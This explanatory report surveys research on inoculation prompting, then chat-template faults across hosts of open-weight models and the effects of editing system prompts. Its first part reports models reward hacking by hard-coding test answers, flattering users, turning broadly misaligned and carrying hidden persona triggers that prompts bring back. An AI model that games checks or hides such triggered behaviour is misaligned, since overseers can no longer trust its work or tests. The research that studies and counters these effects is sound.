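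In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether smaller open models still learned useful skills when trained with inoculation prompts. In one of four settings, they trained the Qwen2 7B base model on programming solutions that passed the one test shown in the task by hard-coding the expected answer. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the check without doing the task. The inoculation prompts told the model to write code that passes only this test. Although every training example cheated, with two of the four prompts the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

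The other settings concerned a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery of users who propose an answer to a mathematics problem, and abusive replies on Reddit. Most of the inoculation prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour, usually by more than Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, which adds a corrective prompt only at test time. However, small changes in wording could undo the benefit. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

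Suppressing a behaviour also doesn't necessarily teach a model the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilds the mathematics test to rule out shortcuts and reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

### Why asking for a trait might prevent it

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training data less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change. The supervised fine-tuning loss shows how this could work. Suppose a model can start its reply in either Spanish or English, and the training example is in Spanish. If the model gives Spanish a probability of p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of Spanish has magnitude 1 − p.

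Without a special prompt, p might be 0.01, which gives a loss of 4.6 and a push of 0.99. With "You always speak in Spanish" in front, p might be 0.90, which gives a loss of 0.11 and a push of 0.10, so the same example moves the model towards Spanish about a tenth as strongly. The push towards capitals is unchanged because the prompt does not mention them.

If this is right, prompts that elicit the trait more strongly before training should work better. Wichers and colleagues compared the strength of elicitation with how well each prompt worked, and found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. Tan and colleagues also taught a Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." That sentence then worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, so the association mattered more than the wording. A similar experiment that paired "You are Alice"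 with capitals had a weaker effect.

But the explanation is incomplete. In a fifth case, Wichers and colleagues' prompts elicited no reward hacking from the Qwen2 base model, yet they still worked as inoculation. If a model ignores a prompt before fine-tuning, its output probabilities are the same with or without the prompt, so fine-tuning should at first push it towards reward hacking just as strongly.

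In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) propose an additional cause, which they call *conditionalization*. Any text that appears in every training example can become a cue, and the model may learn to show what it was taught only when that cue is present. Removing the cue would then suppress wanted and unwanted traits alike, whatever the cue says.

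To test this, Riché and Warncke trained models under irrelevant system prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In some of their seven set-ups, these prompts also suppressed traits. In the test with Spanish and capitals, the irrelevant prompts unexpectedly made the traits generalise better. Tan et al. and Wichers et al. had found unrelated prompts much less effective than relevant ones, so the prompt's meaning matters too. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the published benefit, but they cannot say how much.

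They also tried replacing the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that no fixed text could serve as a cue. This restored most of the wanted traits, but in most set-ups it also brought back the unwanted ones. Each of their results comes from a single training run.

### Inoculation in Anthropic's production training

Both October papers studied only supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in the company's production environments also became misaligned more broadly. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. The inoculation prompt was in the model's context both when it generated its attempts and when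 training updated it on them, but the tests used their own system prompts.

Anthropic also tested another version, in which it rewrote the prompts of finished attempts to permit hacking and fine-tuned a model on the results. The model was still misaligned, especially in tests where it acts as an agent. Ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-like prompts, removed the misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some agentic tests.

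Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues, including Mallen, needed quite specific ones. To write a specific prompt, the developer must know in advance how the model will cheat. One plausible reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies with the prompt present, so the prompt has already made them fairly likely. A stored reply from another source, as in supervised fine-tuning, may be unlikely even after a general request to misbehave. However, Tan and colleagues' general prompt about malice worked in supervised fine-tuning.

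A prompt that permits hacking also carries a risk specific to reinforcement learning, because it can lead the model to try more hacks, and training strengthens the ones that succeed.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

A trait that disappears when its training prompt is removed may return under that prompt or a similar one. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the security of the model's code could bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant, then testing it under harmless prompts. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers in this model, but not in the original model or one trained on secure code.

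In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, all requested in an unusual format, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. It then gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when the question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared when there was no system prompt, but it appeared nearly 100% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. It also appeared under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!" the rate ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others, although the models differed only in their random training seed. A different inoculation prompt left fewer such triggers, so these results show what can happen but can't be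 assumed to be typical.

A model can learn the same kind of dependence without an inoculation prompt. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in four of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. The training data in the first three contained no fixed inoculation prompt.

| Model and training data | Ordinary test | Test with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chats | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | Request to answer as a Python string |
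| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0 | 0.41 | Request to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1 | Statement that the answer is for a class |
| GPT-4.1, Hitler persona with inoculation | 6 | 13 | The inoculation prompt |

In the case in the first row, a developer who ran only the ordinary test would have concluded that the harmless chats had solved the problem. Harmless training afterwards worked much better, but the difference was clear only in tests with the cue, because both models did almost equally well on the ordinary tests.

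Other groups have found similar triggers. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that traits came back under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) moved inoculation to midtraining and marked unsafe examples with a new token. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, every system prompt they tested that contained the token raised misalignment, and prompts that negated it often did too.

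An inoculation prompt used in training does not always fully bring back the unwanted behaviour when it appears again at test time. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some of the protection persisted when the inoculation prompt was present at test time.

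Riché and colleagues tried to avoid creating a textual trigger. They first trained a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. They then froze this adapter and kept it attached while a second adapter learned the task, and discarded the first afterwards. Since training used no special prompt, none could become a trigger. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting left triggers, they found none with the basic version of this method, but it retained less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting.

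### When a prompt contains a behaviour and when it does not

The goblin habit trained under the Nerdy prompt also appeared under other prompts, while inoculation prompting relies on traits staying with the prompt they were trained under. The two findings conflict less than they seem, partly because containment is a matter of degree. Goblins were about 78 times as common under the Nerdy prompt, so by that measure most of the habit stayed there. It was still noticeable elsewhere because the other 97.5% of responses are so numerous. An experiment with a few hundred test questions could easily have found no goblins outside the Nerdy prompt.

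The prompts also differed in how directly they asked for the trait. An inoculation prompt names the behaviour, which makes it likely before training begins, so the model has little left to learn. The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, but a playful reply need not mention goblins. The reward tended to favour playful replies that mentioned them over other playful replies to the same request, so training still pushed the model towards goblins. By Tan and colleagues' explanation, the Nerdy prompt would have been a poor inoculation against creatures, and a prompt that explicitly asked for goblins might have done more to keep them from appearing under other prompts. Nobody has reported testing this.

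Behaviour can also spread when replies are separated from their original prompts, because the model then learns to produce it under any prompt. In the inoculation experiments, the researchers attached the prompt to every example that showed the trait. At OpenAI, model outputs from one training stage went into the next.

Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that Anthropic's result looks better than theirs partly because Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts. To imitate this with supervised fine-tuning, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using answers that either GPT-4.1 or a Qwen model had written under the inoculation prompt. When the test included that prompt, 11.6% of replies to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Harmless prompts and prompts opposite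 to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misaligned replies in the model trained on its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from learning from its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning, 6.3% when the reasoning was removed from the same examples, and 18.4% when the answers were written without any reasoning. A line of reasoning such as "the user wants a wrong answer" may have some of the same effect as an inoculation prompt. Finally, reward hacking may be less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is, in which case there would be less misalignment to contain.

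These explanations are reasonable, but the experiments behind them only approximate reinforcement learning. Anthropic also measured its 75% to 90% reduction without the inoculation prompt, so the result does not cover cases where a similar prompt appears.

### Contrast data

If training under one system prompt leaves the behaviour under other prompts undetermined, an obvious remedy is to add *contrast data*, which are examples of how the model should respond when that prompt is absent. For the garden shop, these would be ordinary conversations whose replies are helpful and contain no puns.

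Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested this in six set-ups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary with reckless financial advice. Most of the training replies showed both traits, but 5% were clean, meaning that they showed only the wanted one. The method works as follows:

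1. Put the inoculation prompt in front of every reply that is not known to be clean.
2. Give the clean replies many different prompts. Some are neutral, some state an unrelated fact, some ask for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and some tell the model to reject the inoculation prompt.
3. Repeat the clean replies until they fill 25% of the training run.

The table shows how strongly the unwanted trait appeared, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six kinds of test prompt that contained no instruction to show it. The six kinds include negations of the inoculation prompt and prompts that share its structure or keywords. The last column is for models trained only on clean replies, which a developer with mixed data would not have.

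| Unwanted trait | Inoculation alone | With contrast data | Clean replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Reckless financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Contrast data reduced the unwanted trait in all six cases. Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% for the models trained on financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine. The rates before any training were 3.3%, 7.1% and 4.0%, in the same order, so the financial and medical models were still worse than before training.

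The varied prompts account for part of the gain. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean replies just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on all of them, the results improved less. Mislabelling bad replies as clean made the unwanted trait much more common under ordinary prompts, but leaving clean replies under the inoculation prompt did little harm. Inoculating a reply is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure whether it is clean.

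Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, in which they discarded the mixed replies and trained on the clean 5% alone, repeated about 20 times. On flattery, poetic style and medical advice, this matched or beat their method on both the wanted and the unwanted trait. It failed badly on financial advice, where 287 of 600 test replies were too garbled to score. Whether the mixed replies are worth keeping therefore depends on how much a model can learn from them that it can't learn from a few clean examples.

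Contrast data under other prompts does not remove the original trigger, so the model still shows the trait when the inoculation prompt returns. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues also replaced up to half of the bad replies under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the trait weakened roughly in proportion. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the same idea after inoculation, training the model to respond to the inoculation prompt as it would with no system prompt.

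Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models to show the trait only when the inoculation prompt came with a password. The models showed the trait much less when the password was wrong or missing. A provider could delete the password from customers' requests before they reach the model, although other wording might still bring out the trait.

All of these experiments used traits the researchers had chosen in advance, and clean and bad versions of the same replies. The researchers did not search systematically for prompts that might defeat the training. Real training data contain many traits at once, and contrast data can target only those that someone has identified. For example, OpenAI would have had no reason to collect playful replies without goblins before it noticed the goblins.

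## Shipping a chat template with open weights

A company that serves its own model controls every step between a customer's message and the reply. When it publishes the weights, others take over most of those steps. Some people run the model on their own computers, and many use it through *hosts*, companies that run open models and sell API access. They may all start from the same parameters, but the model's behaviour also depends on files and settings that a host can change or overlook.

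### What a release has to contain

| Part of the release | What it determines | How an outside host may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the network computes | Stores them at lower precision or compresses the model |
| Tokenizer and its settings | The token IDs, and which tokens end a reply | Uses a file with the wrong end token |
| Chat template | The sequence the network receives | Uses an old or simplified copy |
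| Recommended system prompt | The default behaviour the developer tested | Leaves it out or adds another |
| Sampling settings | How the software picks each token | Applies its own defaults |
| Rule for earlier reasoning | What the model can read of its own past work | Drops reasoning that the model needs |

The main sampling settings are *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent as it rises, and *top-p*, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share.

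A chat template is a program that runs on every request, so changing it can alter a model's behaviour even when the weights stay the same. Developers should therefore review, test and version templates as they would any other code.

A published score can depend on most of these parts, in which case someone who has only the weights could not reproduce it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax, gives its model M2.7 a score of 77.8 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. For this test, MiniMax used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, and edited the search software's system prompt and tool descriptions. Whenever a search filled more than 30% of the model's maximum input, the software deleted all earlier replies and tool results.

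### gpt-oss on eleven hosts

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with the new Harmony format, and hosts had to adapt their software quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ran the larger version 32 times on each host on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives the median scores, in per cent, from the first test and an update on 20 August.

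| Host | First test | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3 |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so Parasail's median was one problem below the best and Azure's was four below. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which ignored the requested reasoning effort and ran every "high" request at "medium". Harmony puts the effort level in the system message, so the model received a different prompt from the one the testers requested. Azure's score rose to 93.3% after Microsoft updated the software.

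Willison thinks CompactifAI likely scored low because the company sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so the prompt probably has nothing to do with it. Nobody had explained Amazon's result, which was one problem lower in the second test.

### Kimi K2 and the official API

Mathematics problems are single questions without tools, so they are a poor test of whether a host renders tool calls correctly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K2, received many complaints about tool calls on other companies' services and published a test for them called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API.

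*Trigger similarity* concerns when the model calls a tool. Precision, P, is the share of the host's tool calls that came in response to requests where the official API also called a tool. Recall, R, is the share of the official API's tool calls that the host matched with one of its own. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

*Schema accuracy* is the share of the host's tool calls whose arguments have the required form. For example, a call to the garden shop's lookup tool that left out the order number would fail.

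The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025 for the September version of Kimi K2.

| Host or software | Trigger similarity (%) | Tool calls | Schema accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official API | Reference | 1,274 | 100.00 |
| DeepInfra | At least 80 | 1,365 | 100.00 |
| vLLM | At least 80 | 1,325 | 76.00 |
| Together | At least 80 | 1,266 | 71.96 |
| Groq | 69.52 | 1,042 | 100.00 |
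| Nebius | 50.60 | 644 | 84.47 |

Because the model chooses tokens partly at random, even Moonshot's official API averaged only 84% similarity when compared with itself. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 80%. Groq's calls were all well formed, but it often called tools at different times from the official API. Together called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed.

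vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the causes of such failures in detail. In the first test of Kimi K2 on vLLM, only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on the official API. The engineer found three faults:

- *A missing generation prompt.* vLLM passes a template only the settings that it openly declares, as a security measure. Kimi's code accepted the generation-prompt setting without declaring it, so vLLM silently dropped the setting, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply.
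- *An empty message.* vLLM converted empty message text into a list containing an empty text entry. Kimi's template expected plain text and printed the list, brackets and all, into the prompt.
- *A strict parser.* A *parser* is the code that turns the model's output back into tool calls. Kimi K2 labels each call with an ID that begins with "functions." and the tool's name. If the history contained IDs in another style, the model sometimes copied that style, and vLLM's parser then discarded a valid call.

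After Moonshot corrected the template and the tokenizer's settings, the article reports 1,007 successful calls in its table but 971 in its text. Trigger similarity to the official API reached 83.57%, about the same as between repeated runs of the official API. Still, 318 calls were invalid, often because the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available for the current request.

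The official API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. The API also renames old tool-call IDs before they reach the model. Neither step is part of the weights or the template, so the official score of 100% measures Moonshot's whole service, and a host that renders every prompt correctly could still score lower.

Moonshot also sells access to the official API, so it benefits when other hosts look worse. But it has published half of the test requests, so anyone can repeat that part of the test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts the test for another evaluation program.

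### MiniMax-M2 with and without its earlier reasoning

The templates of Qwen3 and gpt-oss remove old reasoning once the user sends a new message. MiniMax wants the opposite for M2, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Let Hₜ be the conversation history at step t, rₜ the reasoning, aₜ the tool call and oₜ the tool's result. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the rule as:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + assistant(rₜ, aₜ) + tool(oₜ)

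The plus sign means appending messages. If a host drops the reasoning, the assistant message contains only aₜ. In the garden shop example, the model's context would include the lookup of order 4417 but not the reason for it or the planned next step.

MiniMax (2025) published scores for M2 with and without its earlier reasoning:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
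| Tau², customer service with tools | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA, general assistant tasks | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The difference on Tau² is larger than most differences between competing models, but the effect varies by task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* later described particularly large gains in web research and software engineering without giving figures, yet software repair had the smallest gain in 2025, at 2.2 points. MiniMax does not say how many times it ran each test, so that gain may be partly due to chance.

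Two things could explain the drop. The model loses information that it would have to work out again, and it receives a kind of history it did not see in training, because MiniMax fine-tuned M2 on conversations with the reasoning in place. The comparison does not separate these effects.

Hosts and applications often drop the reasoning by accident. Many hosts copy the message format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, which, according to MiniMax, has no way to send reasoning back. Hosts have added fields for it under different names. OpenAI's guide for hosts, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), reports that both `reasoning` and `reasoning_content` are in use and recommends the first, while MiniMax's API uses `reasoning_details`. An application that works with one host may therefore lose the reasoning on another without any error. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* attributes much of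 the feedback about M2's weak performance to discarded reasoning.

### Telling template faults from other causes

Users often suspect that a host has *quantized* a model, storing each parameter with fewer bits to save money. Quantization can damage a model, but a moderate reduction in bits may have almost no effect. When vLLM tested Llama 4 Maverick on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge, the 8-bit version scored 80.4, while 16-bit versions scored 80.2 and 80.4 on two kinds of chip. Meta had reported 80.5. A much larger loss at 8 bits would suggest a cause other than quantization.

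The program that runs the network can also contain errors. Digits, an accounting software company, measured about 46% accuracy for Llama 4 Scout on its own benchmark, and 51.9% after updating vLLM. Among other things, the update corrected how parts of the network shared a normalisation step, a fault that would have affected even correctly rendered prompts.

Wrong sampling settings are another common cause of odd benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that they explained a significant portion of the odd scores users sent in. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons, and checks that applications send back the earlier reasoning.

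To separate these causes, the engineer in the Kimi K2 investigation rendered the conversations outside vLLM and sent the finished text to an interface that does not apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights, precision and serving program were the same in both tests, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

### Corrections after release

*Phi-4.* In *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (January 2025), Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, described faults in the files Microsoft had released with this 14-billion-parameter model. The settings used the end-of-text token to mark the end of a reply, although the model's chat format uses ChatML's end marker. They also used the end-of-text token as padding to fill out short training examples. Training software leaves padding out of the loss, so a developer who fine-tuned Phi-4 could also mask out the token that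 teaches the model to stop. The chat template also added the generation prompt even when the software had not requested it.

Unsloth reported that its version scored at least as well as Microsoft's on a public leaderboard. But Unsloth had also converted the model to Llama's architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections. The Microsoft maintainer gugarosa ran further tests and merged the changes in *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*.

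One of the changes caused a new fault, and gugarosa later opened a request on Microsoft's model page to restore the end-of-text token as a second stop token. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gave that token a probability of 0.72 and the ChatML marker only 0.27. Software that stopped only at the ChatML marker therefore ran past the end of the answer and generated unrelated text until it reached the token limit. Unsloth had correctly identified the marker that the chat format calls for, but the model had also learned to stop with the end-of-text token, probably in pretraining. The safest way to choose stop tokens is to measure which ones the model produces at the end of an answer.

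In May 2025, the contributor wukaixingxp (2025) proposed a new Llama 4 tool-calling template for vLLM. Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard rose from 47.78% to 55.97%. Another contributor then noticed that the benchmark never used the template file, because it sent plain text to the model. The gain came from the wording of a long new system prompt, which wukaixingxp had copied into the benchmark by hand.

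The prompt repeated the instruction to call only the listed functions many times. As a result, the model correctly avoided irrelevant functions in 78.70% of cases, up from 44.38%, but called a relevant one in only 77.78%, down from 94.44%. Much of the improvement came from making the model less likely to call any function. A user found that the first version of the template left out the function-calling instructions if the developer supplied a system prompt, so the model used the wrong notation. wukaixingxp changed the template to add a short version of the instructions in that case.

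In *fix*, a request on Gemma 4's model page, lucianommartins proposed several corrections to the chat template. One made it print missing values as "null", as in JSON, instead of Python's "None", and another made it raise an error when tool arguments arrived as text instead of a structured record. A contributor to the forum thread *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request* describes how such text could cause a loop. The template puts the arguments into the history in a broken mixture of two notations, the model imitates the mixture in its next call, the parser rejects that call, and the software adds the failed attempt to the history.

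Google updated Gemma 4 in 2026 without changing the model's name. According to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, the 31-billion-parameter model gained 10.1 points on Tau²'s telecommunications tasks but only 0.4 on the function-calling leaderboard. Fixing faults in how earlier tool calls are rendered could produce this pattern, since those faults do the most damage in long conversations. But the scores cover the whole update, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the template.

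Much of the information about recent Qwen models' chat templates comes from users who publish their own fixes. On a page that credits most of the work to Frédéric Guigand, scchow alleges that the official Qwen3.8 template stops with an error if a developer turns reasoning off, and sometimes puts an empty reasoning block before real reasoning in the history. scchow also blames empty blocks in earlier templates for making models abandon more than 80% of turns early, but does not explain how this was measured.

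The replacement template corrects the rendering, but it also adds warnings after failed tool calls and rewrites the instructions about tools, so the model receives text that Alibaba did not write. An update in August 2026 fixed a version of the template that silently dropped some tool arguments and let reasoning tags leak into the history. The project's 101 automated checks test the rendered text, not the quality of the model's answers.

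Corrections to a chat template do not reach everyone, because converted model files contain their own copy, which stays the same until someone replaces the file. Some channels also distribute a different template. The Gemma 4 template in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, for example, has places for a system message, a user message and a reply, but none for tools.

### Conflicting advice on system prompts

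In its January 2025 model card for R1, DeepSeek advised against using a system prompt and told developers to put all instructions in the user message. In the card for the May 2025 update, R1-0528, it said the model now supported system prompts. Unsloth's edited copy of a later DeepSeek model's template combines all the system messages in a conversation into one text. It also leaves reasoning off by default, so the model does not reason unless the developer or host turns it on.

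Mu and colleagues found that R1 followed system prompts less reliably than a much smaller model they had trained to follow them, which fits the early advice to move system text into the user message. That advice applied to one version, however, and hosts that still do this for newer DeepSeek models are following outdated advice.

Other developers recommend the opposite, as Mistral AI did for Mistral Large. Meta suggests a system prompt for Llama 4 that describes a friendly conversationalist, and says that a good prompt can reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. For tool calls with the same model, wukaixingxp recommends that most users send no system prompt, but only because the template then adds its own long default, so the advice amounts to using that default. Qwen2's template also adds a default, though a shorter one.

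### Checking a host

The easiest check uses *reference renderings*, which are lists of messages that the model's developer publishes with the exact text each list should produce. A host can compare its output with them in seconds. The examples need to include difficult conversation histories, because a simple question and answer would not have revealed Kimi K2's problem with empty messages. They also need to pass through the host's complete software, because in that case vLLM had altered the message before the template ran.

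A stricter check compares the token IDs one by one, which also catches errors in tokenization. Rendering is deterministic, so this check gives a definite answer, unlike a benchmark. A customer can do it only if the host reveals the IDs. It covers only the input, so it misses wrong sampling settings, reduced precision and faulty parsers. It also can't find mistakes in the reference, so a host that matched Microsoft's original Phi-4 files exactly would have copied their faults.

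*Conformance tests* examine the replies instead. OpenAI's test for gpt-oss, which Kundel describes, sends requests that should lead to tool calls and checks whether the model called the right tool and whether the API returned the right fields. A host should have no invalid requests and score over 90% on two measures, the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of several attempts and the share that succeed in all of them. The second is much harder, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time would pass all of five independent attempts on only 59% of tasks. Kundel calls the test a smoke test, a quick search for major faults, and recommends running full benchmarks as well.

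Full benchmarks find subtler problems but take more computing time. Moonshot's newer verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test requires long outputs because some precision losses don't show up in short answers. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A host can change its software after being tested, so Moonshot plans to publish a leaderboard and keep it up to date, and Artificial Analysis continues to publish repeated tests of gpt-oss on different hosts.

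These tests measure whether a host preserves a model's abilities. None of the six checks in Moonshot's verifier measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests or follows its system prompt, although the template can affect both. For example, a host could drop the system role and still get a perfect score in mathematics.

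## Changing the system prompt of a released product

Companies that run their own chatbots and coding agents edit the system prompt after release. If users find a product too wordy or too flattering, the company can add a line to the prompt that takes effect in every new conversation at once. The change needs no training run, and the company can delete the line if it makes things worse. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told a reporter that such an edit can alter behaviour quickly without a full update (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

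A system prompt edit works only where the prompt is present, so OpenAI's instruction against goblins applied only to Codex. Such edits can also have unintended effects.

### Why the effect is hard to predict

When developers add an instruction to a system prompt, they can usually expect the model to do more of what they directly asked. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, studied revisions to Skills, which are instruction files for coding agents. On requests written so that a rule applied, adding the rule raised compliance by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 open models. The correctness of the finished work rose less, by 10 points in the three agents whose output people judged. In about one in five combinations of rule and model, the rule made the input longer without a detectable gain.

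The side effects are harder to foresee, partly because each model has had different training. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts tuned for one model and tested them on another, using chess puzzles. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised average accuracy, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferred system prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of drawing inferences from text, but they changed the receiving models' answers to almost a tenth of the questions.

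A company that replaces the model in a product may therefore have to rewrite the prompt. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, whose formatting rules differ considerably. One version bars bullet points from reports and explanations unless the user asks for them, while the other allows them where they make complex content clearer.

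Instructions within one prompt also affect each other, because the network can use the text under a heading for other purposes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, tested an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score how well a candidate fits a job, from 1 to 5. Adding one irrelevant job type to a shared rules file raised the average score by 0.17, while adding 200 lines about judging recipes had no clear effect. The estimate is rough because it rests on 12 job descriptions. None of the agent's recommendations changed, but a shift of this size could reorder candidates whom an employer ranks by score.

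Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, removed 22 blocks of instructions, one at a time, from a larger prompt, that of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. With Claude Haiku 4.5, each removal lowered the average score for following instructions. The largest drop, from removing the block about time estimates, was 14 points. That block's own test was one of 22, so it could account for at most 4.5 of those points, and the model must also have followed other instructions less well. When Mason translated the prompt into Spanish, most removals raised the average. Each test ran only three times, and the model judged some of its own replies, so the individual figures are uncertain.

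Because of such interactions, a line can pass its tests and still cause harm later. The invented figures below are for a coding agent with two new lines in its prompt.

| New lines in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 73% |
| Length limit only | 73% |
| Second line only | 73% |
| Both | 70% |

The interaction is the effect of the length limit when the second line is present, minus its effect when that line is absent: (70 − 73) − (73 − 73) = −3 points. A team that tested the limit before a colleague added the second line would have measured no drop.

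### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began to report that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the reports to three changes in the software around the models. None of the changes affected the API.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
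| Old reasoning removed from resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic says this makes the model smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. The company tried to reduce the wordiness through training, prompting and changes to the product. One line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no loss of quality, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

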